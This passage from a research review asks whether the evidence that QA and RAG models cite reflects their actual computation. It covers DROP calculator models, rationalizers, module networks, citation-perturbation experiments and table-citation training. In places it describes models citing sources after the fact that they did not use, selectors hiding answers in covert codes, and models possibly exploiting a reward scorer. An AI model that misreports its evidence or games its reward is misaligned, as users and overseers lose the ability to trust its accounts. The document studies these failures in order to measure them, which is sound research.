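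The researchers used four kinds of context: one passage that conflicted with the model's memory, one irrelevant passage that contained a tempting wrong answer, two passages that conflicted with the model's memory in different ways, and one irrelevant passage with one conflicting passage. They also tested the pairs in reverse order. They used four datasets and five open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the largest being Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

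They compared four ways of producing highlights. Feature ablation replaces one token at a time and measures how much the model's score for its answer changes. Integrated gradients estimates each token's contribution from how sensitive that score is to small changes in the token's vector. The third method uses the weights of one attention head in the last layer. The fourth, their own method MechLight, searches all layers for the attention head that most favours the model's answer over a rival answer, and highlights the tokens to which that head gives most weight.

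MechLight did best overall. When the model had two passages, MechLight's top five scores removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which passage the answer came from, compared with 17.9% for feature ablation. Integrated gradients and the last-layer attention weights helped little here. They also did badly at showing whether the model had answered from a conflicting passage or from memory, removing about 9% of the uncertainty.

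These figures are low, given that the model only had to copy a word or remember one. All the methods got worse with longer contexts. With two long passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, and the two attention methods favoured the earlier one, regardless of which the model had used.

MechLight also requires the rival answer in advance. Sun and colleagues could supply it because they had built the questions, but someone reading a model's answer to the census question would have no rival answer to supply.

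Sun and colleagues were surprised that integrated gradients and attention did so poorly, since both had scored well on two deletion tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they take the better results of feature ablation and MechLight as a sign that faithfulness scores and usefulness go together. Both observations can be true, but together they give little reason to treat a good deletion score as proof that a highlight points to the right source.

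The researchers also read 50 failures from each dataset, in which the model had copied an answer from the passage but none of the five highlighted tokens was that answer. In the datasets with short contexts, about a third of the failures had highlights on punctuation or common words such as "the". In those with long contexts, the highlights often fell on names and descriptions near the answer. These highlights may sometimes be faithful, because a model needs the club's name to find the right city, just as it needs the word "Cahul" to find 28,763.

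Sun and colleagues' framework covers only answers that come from a single source, and they leave questions that combine several pieces of evidence to future work. A version for sums could give the towns made-up populations, chosen so that every set of three towns has a different total. If the model's answer matched one of these totals, that would be strong evidence of which numbers it had added, and researchers could compare those numbers with the marked spans. Current models that cite their sources also need causal tests, although they often generate the citation as part of their text.

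## Can a model be built or trained so that its spans show its computation?

Digit swaps and deletion tests examine the spans of a finished model. A designer can instead try to make the spans part of the computation, so that we know without a test that the model used them. Several designs do this for some step, but the difficulty is usually in the steps before or after it.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a calculator

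Unlike GenBERT, most DROP models of its time chose numbers from the passage and left the arithmetic to an ordinary program.

NAQANet, the model that Dua and colleagues published with DROP, lists every number in the passage and gives each one a plus, a minus or a zero. A program then adds up the signed numbers. For the census question, the numbers for Cahul, Soroca and Orhei should each get a plus and the other 12 numbers a zero.

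The network chooses each sign separately, so the signs don't always make sense together. One DROP passage gives 55,893 Chinese nationals and 48,341 Europeans living in Bangkok. Asked how many more Chinese nationals there are, NAQANet gave the first number a minus and every other number a zero, and answered −55,893. To avoid such errors, MTMSN, the model in *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2019), produces a few likely expressions and scores each one as a whole. Without this step, its F1 on DROP fell by 1.8 points.

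Andor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Giving BERT a Calculator*, had the network choose an operation and point to its arguments in the text. For the Bangkok question, their model chose Diff(55893, 48341), and the program returned 7552. The network combines the vectors of the two numbers' first tokens to score the pair for each operation, and the program runs the expression with the highest score. To add three numbers, the model takes its 128 best sums of two and tries adding a third number to each. One of the paper's examples uses the Moldovan census, adding Ungheni's 32,828 to Cahul's 28,763 to get 61,591.

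The expression is exactly what the program executed. If someone changes 55,893 to 56,893 and the network chooses the same expression, the answer must rise by 1,000. The expression also records the operation and the order of the arguments, which a list of spans leaves out. It can include a number that isn't in the passage, because one of the operations subtracts a percentage from 100.

A pointer also constrains the model's input more than a citation does. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1-mini could write the right number and cite the wrong cell. In Andor and colleagues' model, the pointer supplies the number, so a pointer to the wrong place gives the wrong input unless the same number appears there too.

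Keeping this record didn't make the models less accurate on DROP. The smaller version of MTMSN had an F1 of 72.8 on the development questions, and GenBERT, which is about the same size, had 72.3. Andor and colleagues reached 81.7 with a larger BERT and some extra training data.

However, these models give no evidence for many counting questions. When asked how many field goals a kicker named Stover made, Andor and colleagues' model chooses 4 from a built-in list of the digits 0 to 9, without pointing to any field goals. NAQANet and MTMSN count similarly, and counts made up 13.4% of the answers from the larger version of MTMSN. NeRd, another DROP model, does better because it can write an expression that counts particular spans of the passage.

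The expression also doesn't explain why the network chose those numbers. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested NeRd on shortened questions, its expressions still accurately recorded what the program calculated, but the network must often have been guessing which calculation to use.

### Wrong expressions with right answers

DROP supplies no expressions to train on, so researchers usually search for all the simple expressions that give the right answer and train the model to raise their combined probability. This also rewards expressions that give the right answer by coincidence, as with Dua and colleagues' semantic parsers.

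Suppose a passage reports that a town had 12 mills in 1914 and 16 in 1918, and the question is how many mills it gained. The right expression is 16 − 12 = 4, but 1918 − 1914 is also 4. Andor and colleagues minimize

loss = −log Σ P(d | question, passage),

where the sum covers every expression d that gives the right answer. If the model assigns 0.1 to the mills and 0.6 to the years, the total is 0.7. The loss would be the same if the two probabilities were the other way round.

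Training can strengthen the mistake. The gradient raises the score of each matching expression by an amount proportional to its current probability. Here that amount is 0.6 × (1/0.7 − 1) = 0.26 for the years and 0.04 for the mills, so the wrong expression's score rises six times as much. Other training examples may correct this, since subtracting the years will usually give the wrong number of mills. If they don't, the model will answer 4 instead of 7 for a town that went from 12 mills to 19 over the same period.

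Such coincidences are common in DROP. *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering* (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a question about how many yards longer Rob Bironas's longest field goal was than John Carney's only one. The right expression is 40 − 36, but 10 − 6 also gives 4, and so does 41 − 37, where 41 is the length of a touchdown pass. For questions with a number answer, Min, Chen and colleagues found a mean of 8.2 matching expressions and a median of 3. Andor and colleagues searched a different set of expressions and found more than one match for 36% of the answers that had any.

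A limited search can also leave out the right expression. The search during NAQANet's training covers only sums and differences of two numbers. If a question requires three numbers but some pair happens to give the correct answer, training rewards only the wrong expression.

When several expressions matched the answer, Andor and colleagues' model spread its probability over about six of them early in training but put nearly all of it on one by the end. They take this as a sign that the model learned to resolve the ambiguity. But the gradient favours whichever expression is already most probable, so a model could become just as certain of a wrong one.

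Min and colleagues train only on the matching expression to which the model currently gives the highest probability. With a BERT model, this raised the share of DROP's number questions answered exactly right from 39.7% to 52.8%. On the Bironas question, the model's most likely expression was 40 − 36 after 8,000 training steps, 37 − 36 after 16,000 and 40 − 36 again after 32,000. They checked 50 development questions by hand and found that 92% of the right answers came from the right expression.

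Many questions have only one plausible expression, which makes that figure less reassuring. *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* (Shao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) looked at harder cases. It trained NeRd in three ways and took 50 questions on which all three versions gave the right answer but reached it differently. Min and colleagues' method had the right solution for 5 of the 50, a variant that trains only on confident expressions for 15, and the paper's own method for 29. Their F1 scores on DROP were 71.9, 72.4 and 72.9 respectively, so accuracy barely reflected this difference.

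Their method trains a second network to reconstruct the question from the expression, and NeRd then trains on the expression that lets this network reconstruct the question best. In the mills example, 1918 − 1914 fits a question about how many years passed, while 16 − 12 fits one about mills. The method therefore uses the question's wording to choose between expressions that give the same answer. NeRd still misses arguments, though. On a question about Sebastian Janikowski's field goals, it should have compared all four but pointed to only two. Shao and colleagues suspect this is because sorting expressions for number answers in the training data never contain more than two numbers.

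A wrong expression still accurately records what the program executed, so someone checking the model can see that it subtracted years, an error they would have no reason to look for if they saw only the right answer.

### Predicting from the selected text alone

A calculator is no help in judging a film review. For such tasks, researchers have built systems in which one network selects some of the words and another makes the prediction from those words alone. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) writes the selection as a mask M, with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for each of the others. If X is the input, the predictor receives only

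Z = M ∘ X,

which keeps the selected words and blanks out the rest.

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) describes training such a system on beer reviews with star ratings for appearance, smell and other qualities. The selector was trained without labels showing which words to choose. Training penalized the system for the error in the predicted rating, for each selected word, and for each point where the selection started or stopped. The last two penalties favor selections made of a few short phrases. For a beer with five stars for appearance, a suitable selection would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

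When predicting appearance, the selector chose 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in sentences that people had labelled as being about appearance. A comparison model that used attention weights scored 80.6% with about as many words. These scores measure the plausibility of the selected words, while the argument for their faithfulness is that the predictor received no other input.

Two networks are hard to train together when one of them makes all-or-nothing choices, so Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) train them separately in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. They first train an ordinary model on the full text and score each word's importance using, for example, the model's attention weights. They keep the highest-scoring 10% to 30% of the words, depending on the dataset, and then train a new classifier that receives only these extracts.

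The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the first model. Poorly chosen words will make the new classifier perform badly, but they are still its only input. Jain and colleagues claim faithfulness only for this classifier.

The predictor must encode the selected words again without the surrounding text, because an encoder's vector for a word also carries information about its context. If MSEGenBERT's decoder received only the encoder's vectors for the marked numbers, those vectors could still carry information about Ungheni or Chisinau. To restrict the decoder to the marked numbers and the question, the model would have to encode them again without the rest of the passage.

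Even then, the choice of words can encode the answer. The selector reads the whole review, so it could decide whether the review is favourable and mark a comma if it is and a full stop if it isn't. The predictor would learn this code and be right every time. It would have used only the punctuation, but that punctuation wouldn't show why the selector judged the review as it did.

A selector can also encode an answer in its choice of numbers. If it may mark up to three of the census passage's 15 numbers, it has 1 + 15 + 105 + 455 = 576 possible selections, enough to give every answer from 0 to 575 its own code. That range covers a large share of DROP's answers but not 72,024. Such a code seems unlikely to develop for sums, because the selector would have to do the arithmetic and learn a code shared with the predictor, when it could just pass on the three populations. By contrast, a code for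 a favourable or unfavourable verdict needs only two signals.

Training the networks separately, as Jain and colleagues do, removes the main incentive to develop a code, but it may not remove every leak. For example, if the first model's attention happens to fall on different words in favourable and unfavourable reviews, for reasons unrelated to their meaning, the new classifier can learn that pattern.

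*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) adds a third network, which tries to predict the answer from the words that the selector left out. The selector is now trained to make this network fail while the network that reads the selected words succeeds. If the selector marked only a comma as a code for the answer, the third network could still read the rest of the review and would usually get the answer right, so training would no longer reward the code.

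This protection is weaker for arithmetic because a sum needs all its arguments. Marking Cahul's population would be enough to stop the third network from calculating the total, so the selector could use its other marks as a code. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists several remedies, including a shared encoder for the selector and predictor, and proposes its own framework for pretrained models.

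The calculator models are a special case of this design in which the predictor can't learn a code because it only does arithmetic. But a network that had already arrived at 4 some other way could still point to any two numbers that happen to differ by 4, and the calculator would return the right answer.

### Networks of small modules

One way to leave less hidden is to divide the work into steps and inspect the result of each. A neural module network does this with a set of small networks, called modules, each meant for one operation. A parser turns the question into a program that connects them. To find the longest touchdown in a football summary, the program is

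find-max-num(find[touchdown]).

The find module should mark every touchdown in the passage, and find-max-num should then pick the largest of their lengths.

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules do what their names suggest. Their model for DROP uses BERT to encode the question and passage. Its modules fall into four groups:

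- Modules that locate text. Find marks mentions of something, filter keeps those that meet a condition, and relocate moves from one piece of text to a related one.
- Modules that look up the number or date belonging to the marked text.
- Modules that compare, count, add or subtract, or pick the largest or smallest number.
- A module called extract-answer, which picks an answer directly from the passage without any intermediate steps.

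Most modules return probabilities instead of a definite choice. The find module outputs attention, a set of weights over the passage's words that sum to 1. The addition module takes two probability distributions over the passage's numbers and computes the probability of each possible sum.

The model learns mainly from final answers, so nothing forces each module to perform its intended operation. Without find-max-num, the program becomes find[touchdown], and find has to pick the longest touchdown by itself to get the answer right. In one passage, Clinton Portis scores on runs of 3 and 2 yards. A version of the model without the sorting modules missed the 2-yard run when it should have marked every touchdown run.

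To measure this, the researchers wrote the correct program for each of 215 development questions and marked the spans that each module should return. They ran the model with these programs, so that mistakes by the parser wouldn't count against the modules. The score for a module's output is

score = −Σᵢ log(attention on gold span i),

where the gold spans are the ones the annotators marked, and lower is better. If there are two gold spans and the module puts 0.5 of its attention on one and 0.25 on the other, the score is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08.

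When a question has several spans, even a perfect module scores above 0, because the spans share a total attention of 1. The best (lowest) possible score is 1.39 for two spans, with 0.5 on each, and 8.05 for five. The average score therefore depends on how many spans the questions have, so it is better for comparing models on the same questions than for judging a single model. A module that puts almost no attention on a span gets a very high score, so a few complete misses can dominate the average.

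The results on DROP are below. F1 is measured on the full development set, and the other columns are scores on the 215 questions. The last column combines the modules that look up numbers and dates.

| Model | F1 | All modules | Find | Filter | Numbers and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained with some programs** | | | | | |
| Answers and programs only | 65.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 | 16.9 | 13.0 |
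| With module supervision | 65.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 7.6 |
| Without sorting and comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| **Trained without programs** | | | | | |
| With extract-answer | 63.5 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Without extract-answer | 60.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 8.5 |

Module supervision also trains the number and date modules on the values they should return, which simple rules extract from the data. This improved the overall score from 11.2 to 6.5 and left F1 about the same. The find and filter modules improved too, although they received no such labels. They supply the text in which the other modules look up numbers, so correcting those modules probably also corrects find and filter.

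Subramanian and colleagues report that removing the sorting and comparison modules worsened the score to 8.4. That score is worse than 6.5 but better than 11.2, so the comparison makes sense only if this version also had module supervision.

Without extract-answer, the score improved from 9.5 to 6.9, but F1 fell by 2.7 points because the module can answer questions that the others can't. When the parser selects extract-answer, the other modules don't learn from that question, and the encoder learns to do the reasoning internally, where it can't be inspected. MSEGenBERT's decoder is also a black box.

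These scores also measure plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard. The case for calling them measures of faithfulness is stronger than it is for MSEGenBERT's spans, because the next module in the program takes the output as its input. Find-max-num does select from the numbers it receives, but it is uncertain how much of the computation an earlier module or the encoder has already done. If find marks only the longest touchdown, find-max-num has only one number to select from, even though the program shows find-max-num as the step that picks the longest.

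To test whether better modules help on new kinds of question, the researchers also trained models on questions that ask for a maximum or use "greater than" and tested them on questions that ask for a minimum or use "less than". They supplied the correct programs throughout. Module supervision raised F1 on the new questions from 32.3 to 78.3. The difference may be so large because a find module that marks only the longest touchdown still leads to the right answer when the question asks for the longest, but not when it asks for the shortest.

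They found no such benefit on an image task, in which a model sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. They compared the image regions that each module picked with regions that annotators had drawn for 536 examples. With a flexible counting module, agreement was only 0.11 on a scale up to 1. In one case, the find module's output was meaningless but the counting module still returned the right number, three, so the counting module must have counted the objects itself.

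A simpler counting module, extra training for find and filter, and hiding the rest of the sentence from each module raised agreement to 0.47, while accuracy fell from 71.2% to 68.7%. The researchers then tested longer programs, programs with more filters, and combinations of modules not seen in training. The more faithful models did no better on any of these, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

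The DROP and image tests differ in more than the type of input. On DROP, the researchers added supervision to one model and changed the operation in the question. On images, they compared models with different counting modules and changed the length or structure of the program. So the DROP result shows that having modules do their intended jobs can help a great deal when a familiar module has to supply the input to a new operation, but it doesn't support a general rule.

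Module networks are also somewhat less accurate. The best version here had an F1 of 65.7, about 7 points below the smaller MTMSN, which uses a BERT of the same size.

### Training a model to cite table cells

Current language models usually write their reasoning and citations as ordinary text, without a separate selector or modules, but training can still improve their citations. In *RSAT*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained six Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to cite better when answering questions about tables. The models write their reasoning in steps, list the table cells that support each step, and then give an answer.

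Training has two stages. The models first imitate 900 worked examples by Claude Opus 4.5, which a program had checked for correct format but not for whether the cells supported the steps. After this stage, nearly all the outputs had the right format, but the citations were poor. In the second stage, a model writes eight responses to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The reward for a response is

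R = answer + 0.3 × validity + 0.5 × faithfulness + 0.2 × parsimony + format.

The answer term is the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, and validity is the share of cited cells that exist in the table. Parsimony is 1 for steps that cite up to three cells and falls to 0 at eight, which discourages a model from citing the whole table. The format term subtracts 1 if a program can't read the output.

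For the faithfulness term, a separate model called DeBERTa estimates the probability that the contents of the cited cells entail the step, meaning that the step must be true if the contents are true. For example, if the census figures were in a table, the cells "Cahul" and "28,763" would probably get a high score for the step "Cahul has 28,763 residents". A step with no citations gets 0.

Averaged over the six models, this score rose from 0.224 after imitation to 0.826 after the second stage. The improvement was uneven, with Qwen 7B reaching 0.977 and Llama 1B only 0.480. The researchers also trained the two largest models without the faithfulness term:

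| Model | Training | Answer F1 | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Imitation only | 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Qwen 7B | Full reward | 0.619 | 0.977 |
| Qwen 7B | Reward without faithfulness | 0.635 | 0.117 |
| Llama 8B | Imitation only | 0.555 | 0.288 |
| Llama 8B | Full reward | 0.647 | 0.972 |
| Llama 8B | Reward without faithfulness | 0.638 | 0.031 |

*RSAT*'s faithfulness score measures whether the cited cells support what the model wrote in each step, not whether the model used those cells to get its answer. Even with a high score, the model could have found its answer in other cells, or remembered it, and then written steps that the cited cells happen to support.

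The table shows that models trained without the faithfulness term cited cells that hardly ever supported their steps, yet their answers were about as good as those of models trained with it. Getting the right answer evidently doesn't depend on citing the right cells, so the reward may have taught the models to write better citations without changing how they find answers.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge another weakness in the score. The same DeBERTa model gave the reward and measured the result, so the models may have learned to write what DeBERTa scores highly. The researchers reply that the score collapses without the faithfulness term, which they think wouldn't happen if the models were merely exploiting the scorer. But a score that the models had learned to exploit would also collapse once training stopped rewarding it. The researchers also point out that answers improved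 along with the citations. In the table, though, answers improved by about the same amount without the faithfulness term, so the improvement probably came from the rest of the reward.

The score may also make models less likely to show their calculations. DeBERTa can easily verify a step that repeats the contents of one cell, but to verify a step that gives the three towns' total as 72,024, it would have to add the numbers in the cited cells, which a small entailment model may not do reliably. After training, some models wrote only one step per answer. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy aren't sure whether this is welcome brevity or a loss of reasoning, and they say the method needs human evaluation.

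Human readers could judge whether the cited cells support the steps, but not whether the model used those cells. To test that, one could change the number in a cited cell, run the model again and check whether the answer changes by the right amount. Training could reward responses that pass this test, but this would require running the model again for every changed table.

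## Do the sources that current language models cite show what they used?

Current language models write their evidence as text. For the census question, a model might quote the sentence with the three populations, put a numbered citation after the total, or list table cells such as B3 and B5. The same decoder writes the answer and the citation, so there is no extraction head to examine, and the citation can depend on the words before it.

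### Before, during and after the answer

A model that quotes 28,763, 22,196 and 21,065 before answering can use the quoted numbers when it generates their sum, 72,024, but it may instead use the original passage, which is still in its input. A citation written after the answer may name the right source, but it can't have affected the answer, because each new token depends only on earlier ones. A citation between two claims in a longer answer can affect only what follows it.

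Some systems use a separate search to add citations after the answer is complete. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call such citations unfaithful by design, because the search has no access to how the model reached its answer.

Whether a model quotes its evidence before or after answering makes little difference to its accuracy. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro label documents and quote their evidence in either order. On 300 examples from each of five datasets, accuracy never differed by more than 5.2 percentage points between the two orders, and GPT-4 did slightly better on four of the five when it answered first. Quoting first could still have changed individual answers, improving some and spoiling about as many others.

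### When is a citation faithful?

Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation. The source must have been among the documents given to the model, must support the statement, and must have causally affected it. Most evaluations check only the second condition, which Wallat and colleagues call correctness.

Their example is a model asked for the capital of Germany, with one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's night-life. If the model produces the answer from memory and then searches for a document that agrees, it may well cite the first one. They call this post-rationalization, and the resulting citation is correct but unfaithful. A model that only searches for the word "Berlin" might cite the night-life document instead, which would be both incorrect and unfaithful.

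Their definition is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's because it also requires support. If a model adds Ungheni's population by mistake and cites it, the citation accurately reflects the calculation but fails the second condition. Only the third condition matters for finding out what a model used.

If a citation shows what the model used, it should pass two tests. When someone changes the relevant information in the cited source, the model should change its statement or get it from another source. Adding irrelevant material to the input shouldn't change the citation as long as the answer stays the same.

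### Planting a phrase in another document

The widely quoted figure that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful comes from the second of these tests. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They used 1,444 real user questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and a search system supplied five Wikipedia passages for each. The model predicted which passages were relevant and which it should cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote one with them.

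The researchers took a phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different document. They then reran the model and checked whether it now cited the altered document for that phrase.

| Document that received the phrase | Test cases | Model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| Judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
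| Cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The new answer repeated the phrase in 63% to 70% of cases, and the percentages in the last column seem to cover only those cases. For random documents, the answer repeated the phrase in 936 of the 1,344 cases, and the model cited the doctored document in 116 of those.

The 57% figure is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation when the researchers put it in a promising place, not the share of ordinary citations that point to a source the model didn't use. In the first run, the model may well have used the document it cited. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so in the second run it may have cited the doctored document as well as the original.

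A deeper problem, which the paper partly acknowledges, is that the test assumes the insertion doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. Once the words "Emperor penguin" appear in a second document, the model may take them from there, in which case the new citation is accurate because the process has changed. Determining whether this happened would require examining the model's internal values.

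### A replication with controls

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a doctored passage could gain the citation only if the original source lost it. They copied four consecutive words from a sentence into another passage and counted a case only if the matching sentence in the new answer cited that passage.

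In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a Batman cartoon's plot summary. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, even though the article about Ledger was still in the input.

They also measured how often the model would have cited the passage without the planted words, and subtracted:

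effect = P(cited | words planted) − P(cited | no words planted)

The subtraction matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. Khan and Bhuyan chose such passages, so the model cited them 100% of the time without the planted words. With the planted words, it cited them 79% to 90% of the time, counting a citation anywhere in the answer. Without the subtraction, that rate would look like widespread post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues' 55% is for the same kind of passage, but they looked for a citation of the particular phrase, so this objection doesn't refute their figure. When Khan and Bhuyan also required the citation to be on the right sentence, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

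Their main results are for retrieved passages that the model hadn't cited for the sentence. They compared the original model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. The table gives the percentage of sentences whose citation moved to the doctored passage:

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
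|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan report a rate of 10.7% for the original model across all four datasets. Pooling the sentences from all four gives a lower rate, 170 of 1,987 (8.6%), because RAGTruth has the most sentences and the lowest rate.

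Training on correct answers evidently didn't make the citations more robust. The experiment would probably have detected a difference of seven points but not one of two or three. The researchers turned off the agents' own searches so that every model got the same passages, and the agents might behave differently in normal use.

The drop from 57% to 14% on Natural Questions doesn't show that models have improved, because the two experiments used different models, phrases and citation rules. The newer test is also harder to fail, since it counts a failure only when the original source loses its citation.

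The control also can't measure how often a citation would move after a harmless edit, because removing the planted words restores the original input exactly, so the model repeats its original answer and the control rate is automatically zero. Appending four unrelated words to the same passage would measure this. Another control, which replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question, offers some reassurance, since the models cited the replacement only 17 times in 7,625.

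None of these answers required a calculation. The census total, 72,024, appears nowhere in the passage, so a model that chose its citations by matching words would not find it there. One could add that number to an unrelated passage and see whether the model cites that passage instead. If it does, one could then change Cahul's population in the census passage and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

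### What makes a model add a citation

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside a model, as Wallat and colleagues had called for. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with a document that either answered the question or was about something else. They told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. After the answer, the model could open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop, and the researchers measured its preference between the two.

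They then replaced some internal values from one run with the values from the other, a technique known as activation patching. The effect of each replacement is

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant),

where each term is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. A score of 1 means that the replacement fully restored the citation in the run with the irrelevant document.

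Many parts of the model affected whether it cited the document. Disrupting a single attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Replacing the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question could switch the citation on or off, even though the question was the same in both runs. Those values seem to encode that the document and the question mention the same country.

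By contrast, the values at the answer itself were not among those that mattered most. Multiplying the outputs of the relevant parts by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were right. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide whether to cite by a shallow rule that runs alongside the process producing the answer.

The experiment doesn't quite establish that the rule is about matching names. The relevant document names Uganda and gives its capital, while the irrelevant one does neither, so a shared name and useful content always go together. A document about Uganda's climate would separate the two, and if the model cited it for the capital, the case for a shallow rule would be much stronger. The model also had only one document to cite, so the experiment tests whether it cites, not which of several numbers it picks.

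### Finding the supporting cells afterwards

For tables, some researchers have stopped relying on the answering model's own citations and built a separate system to find the evidence. *TRACEBACK* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system and a benchmark for it, CiteBench.

The benchmark was built because the existing labels were poor. A check of 500 random examples from each of two older datasets found errors in 21.7% of ToTTo's labels and 55.3% of FetaQA's. One question is which films Pooja Ramachandran played Cathy in. The answer is two films, but the labels also include cells about *Pizza*, in which she played someone else. A method that found exactly the right cells would lose recall when scored against such labels.

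For CiteBench, annotators relabelled about 1,500 examples, 500 from each of these datasets and 513 from AITQA, which has questions about airlines' annual reports. They linked each phrase of the answer to the cells that support it, including cells that matter only for an intermediate step. On 250 examples, the annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.72, which is substantial but low enough that even a perfect method could not be expected to match every label.

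TraceBack uses a language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, for five steps. If the census figures were in a table, it would work on the question and the answer 72,024 roughly as follows:

1. Pick the columns needed for the answer, here the towns and their populations.
2. Pick the rows by writing a filter, which should keep Cahul, Soroca and Orhei.
3. Split the question into smaller ones, such as how many people live in Cahul.
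4. Find the cells that answer each smaller question.
5. Combine the cells and link them to the phrases of the answer.

The third step is for evidence that the answer doesn't mention. If an event lasted 50 seconds, for instance, the table may give only its start and end times. These are the precision and recall for individual cells, in per cent:

| Method | ToTTo | FetaQA | AITQA |
|---|---|---|---|
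| A few examples in the prompt | 14.5 / 10.1 | 27.4 / 17.8 | 2.2 / 4.3 |
| Search for similar rows, then GPT-4o | 39.8 / 37.0 | 52.1 / 46.2 | 32.0 / 66.7 |
| Inseq (a model's gradients and attention) | 42.7 / 53.8 | 56.5 / 44.2 | 19.2 / 97.1 |
| TraceBack | 74.2 / 67.1 | 89.8 / 78.8 | 52.4 / 95.2 |
| TraceBack without smaller questions | 56.0 / 56.3 | 65.4 / 68.3 | 47.2 / 91.8 |
| TraceBack without narrowing the table | 73.1 / 60.1 | 72.9 / 75.8 | 86.3 / 93.1 |

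TraceBack is clearly better than the other methods on ToTTo and FetaQA. On the airline reports, nearly half of the cells it returns are unnecessary, and it does much better without its first two steps, which narrow the table. Anvekar and colleagues call this narrowing generally beneficial and don't explain why it should add irrelevant cells here.

A high score here shows where the support for an answer lies, but not what the answering model used, because TraceBack takes the finished answer as input and never examines the model that produced it. CiteBench has no answering model to examine, because its answers are the reference answers from the older datasets. For ToTTo, these are descriptions of the tables, and a language model wrote questions to match them afterwards.

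This also makes the comparison with Inseq hard to interpret. Inseq's scores come from a model's gradients and attention, so they have at least some connection to the model's processing. If that model relied on a cell that people consider irrelevant, correctly identifying that cell would lower Inseq's precision score.

Anvekar and colleagues also propose FairScore, which needs no human labels. It turns each cell and each part of the answer into a short statement and asks a language model which of them match. On AITQA, FairScore estimated TraceBack's recall at 57%, compared with 96% based on human labels. The researchers attribute the gap to the variety of financial tables, but calculated answers may also contribute. No single cell contains the combined population of three towns, 72,024, so a score that compares statements one at a time could treat that total as unsupported even if the evidence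 includes all three towns' cells.

### Pointing to the exact place

When models have to locate the evidence themselves, they are much worse at identifying exact places than general areas. In *ViTaB-A*, the models received the table and the correct answer and only had to name the supporting cells, so wrong answers don't explain the low accuracy mentioned earlier. Accuracy for tables in Markdown, a text format, fell between that for images and JSON, averaging 25.6% across four models of about 4 billion parameters each and three prompting methods.

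The errors differ by format. In Markdown, the models named the right row 72% of the time but the right column only 30%. In JSON, they named the right row 6% of the time. JSON represents a table as nested text, without visible rows to count, so much of the difficulty may lie in working out a cell's coordinates. A model could use the number in cell B3 without being able to identify the cell.

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for text in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*. Their framework, FullCite, requires a model to follow every claim with a document's identifier and an exact quotation from that document. They used F1 to score the documents and the quotations separately against reference evidence. With instructions alone, Qwen3-8B scored 58.1 for documents and 6.2 for quotations on biomedical questions. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous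 general-knowledge questions, it scored 33.9 for documents and 12.8 for quotations.

Many of the quotations were wrong by only a few words, so a strict comparison of wording can make a model's evidence look far worse than it is. To correct these errors, the researchers added a step that replaces a faulty quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document, and Qwen's quotation score on ASQA was then 61.9. When they instead let the model generate only tokens that continue an exact quotation, the score was 55.1.

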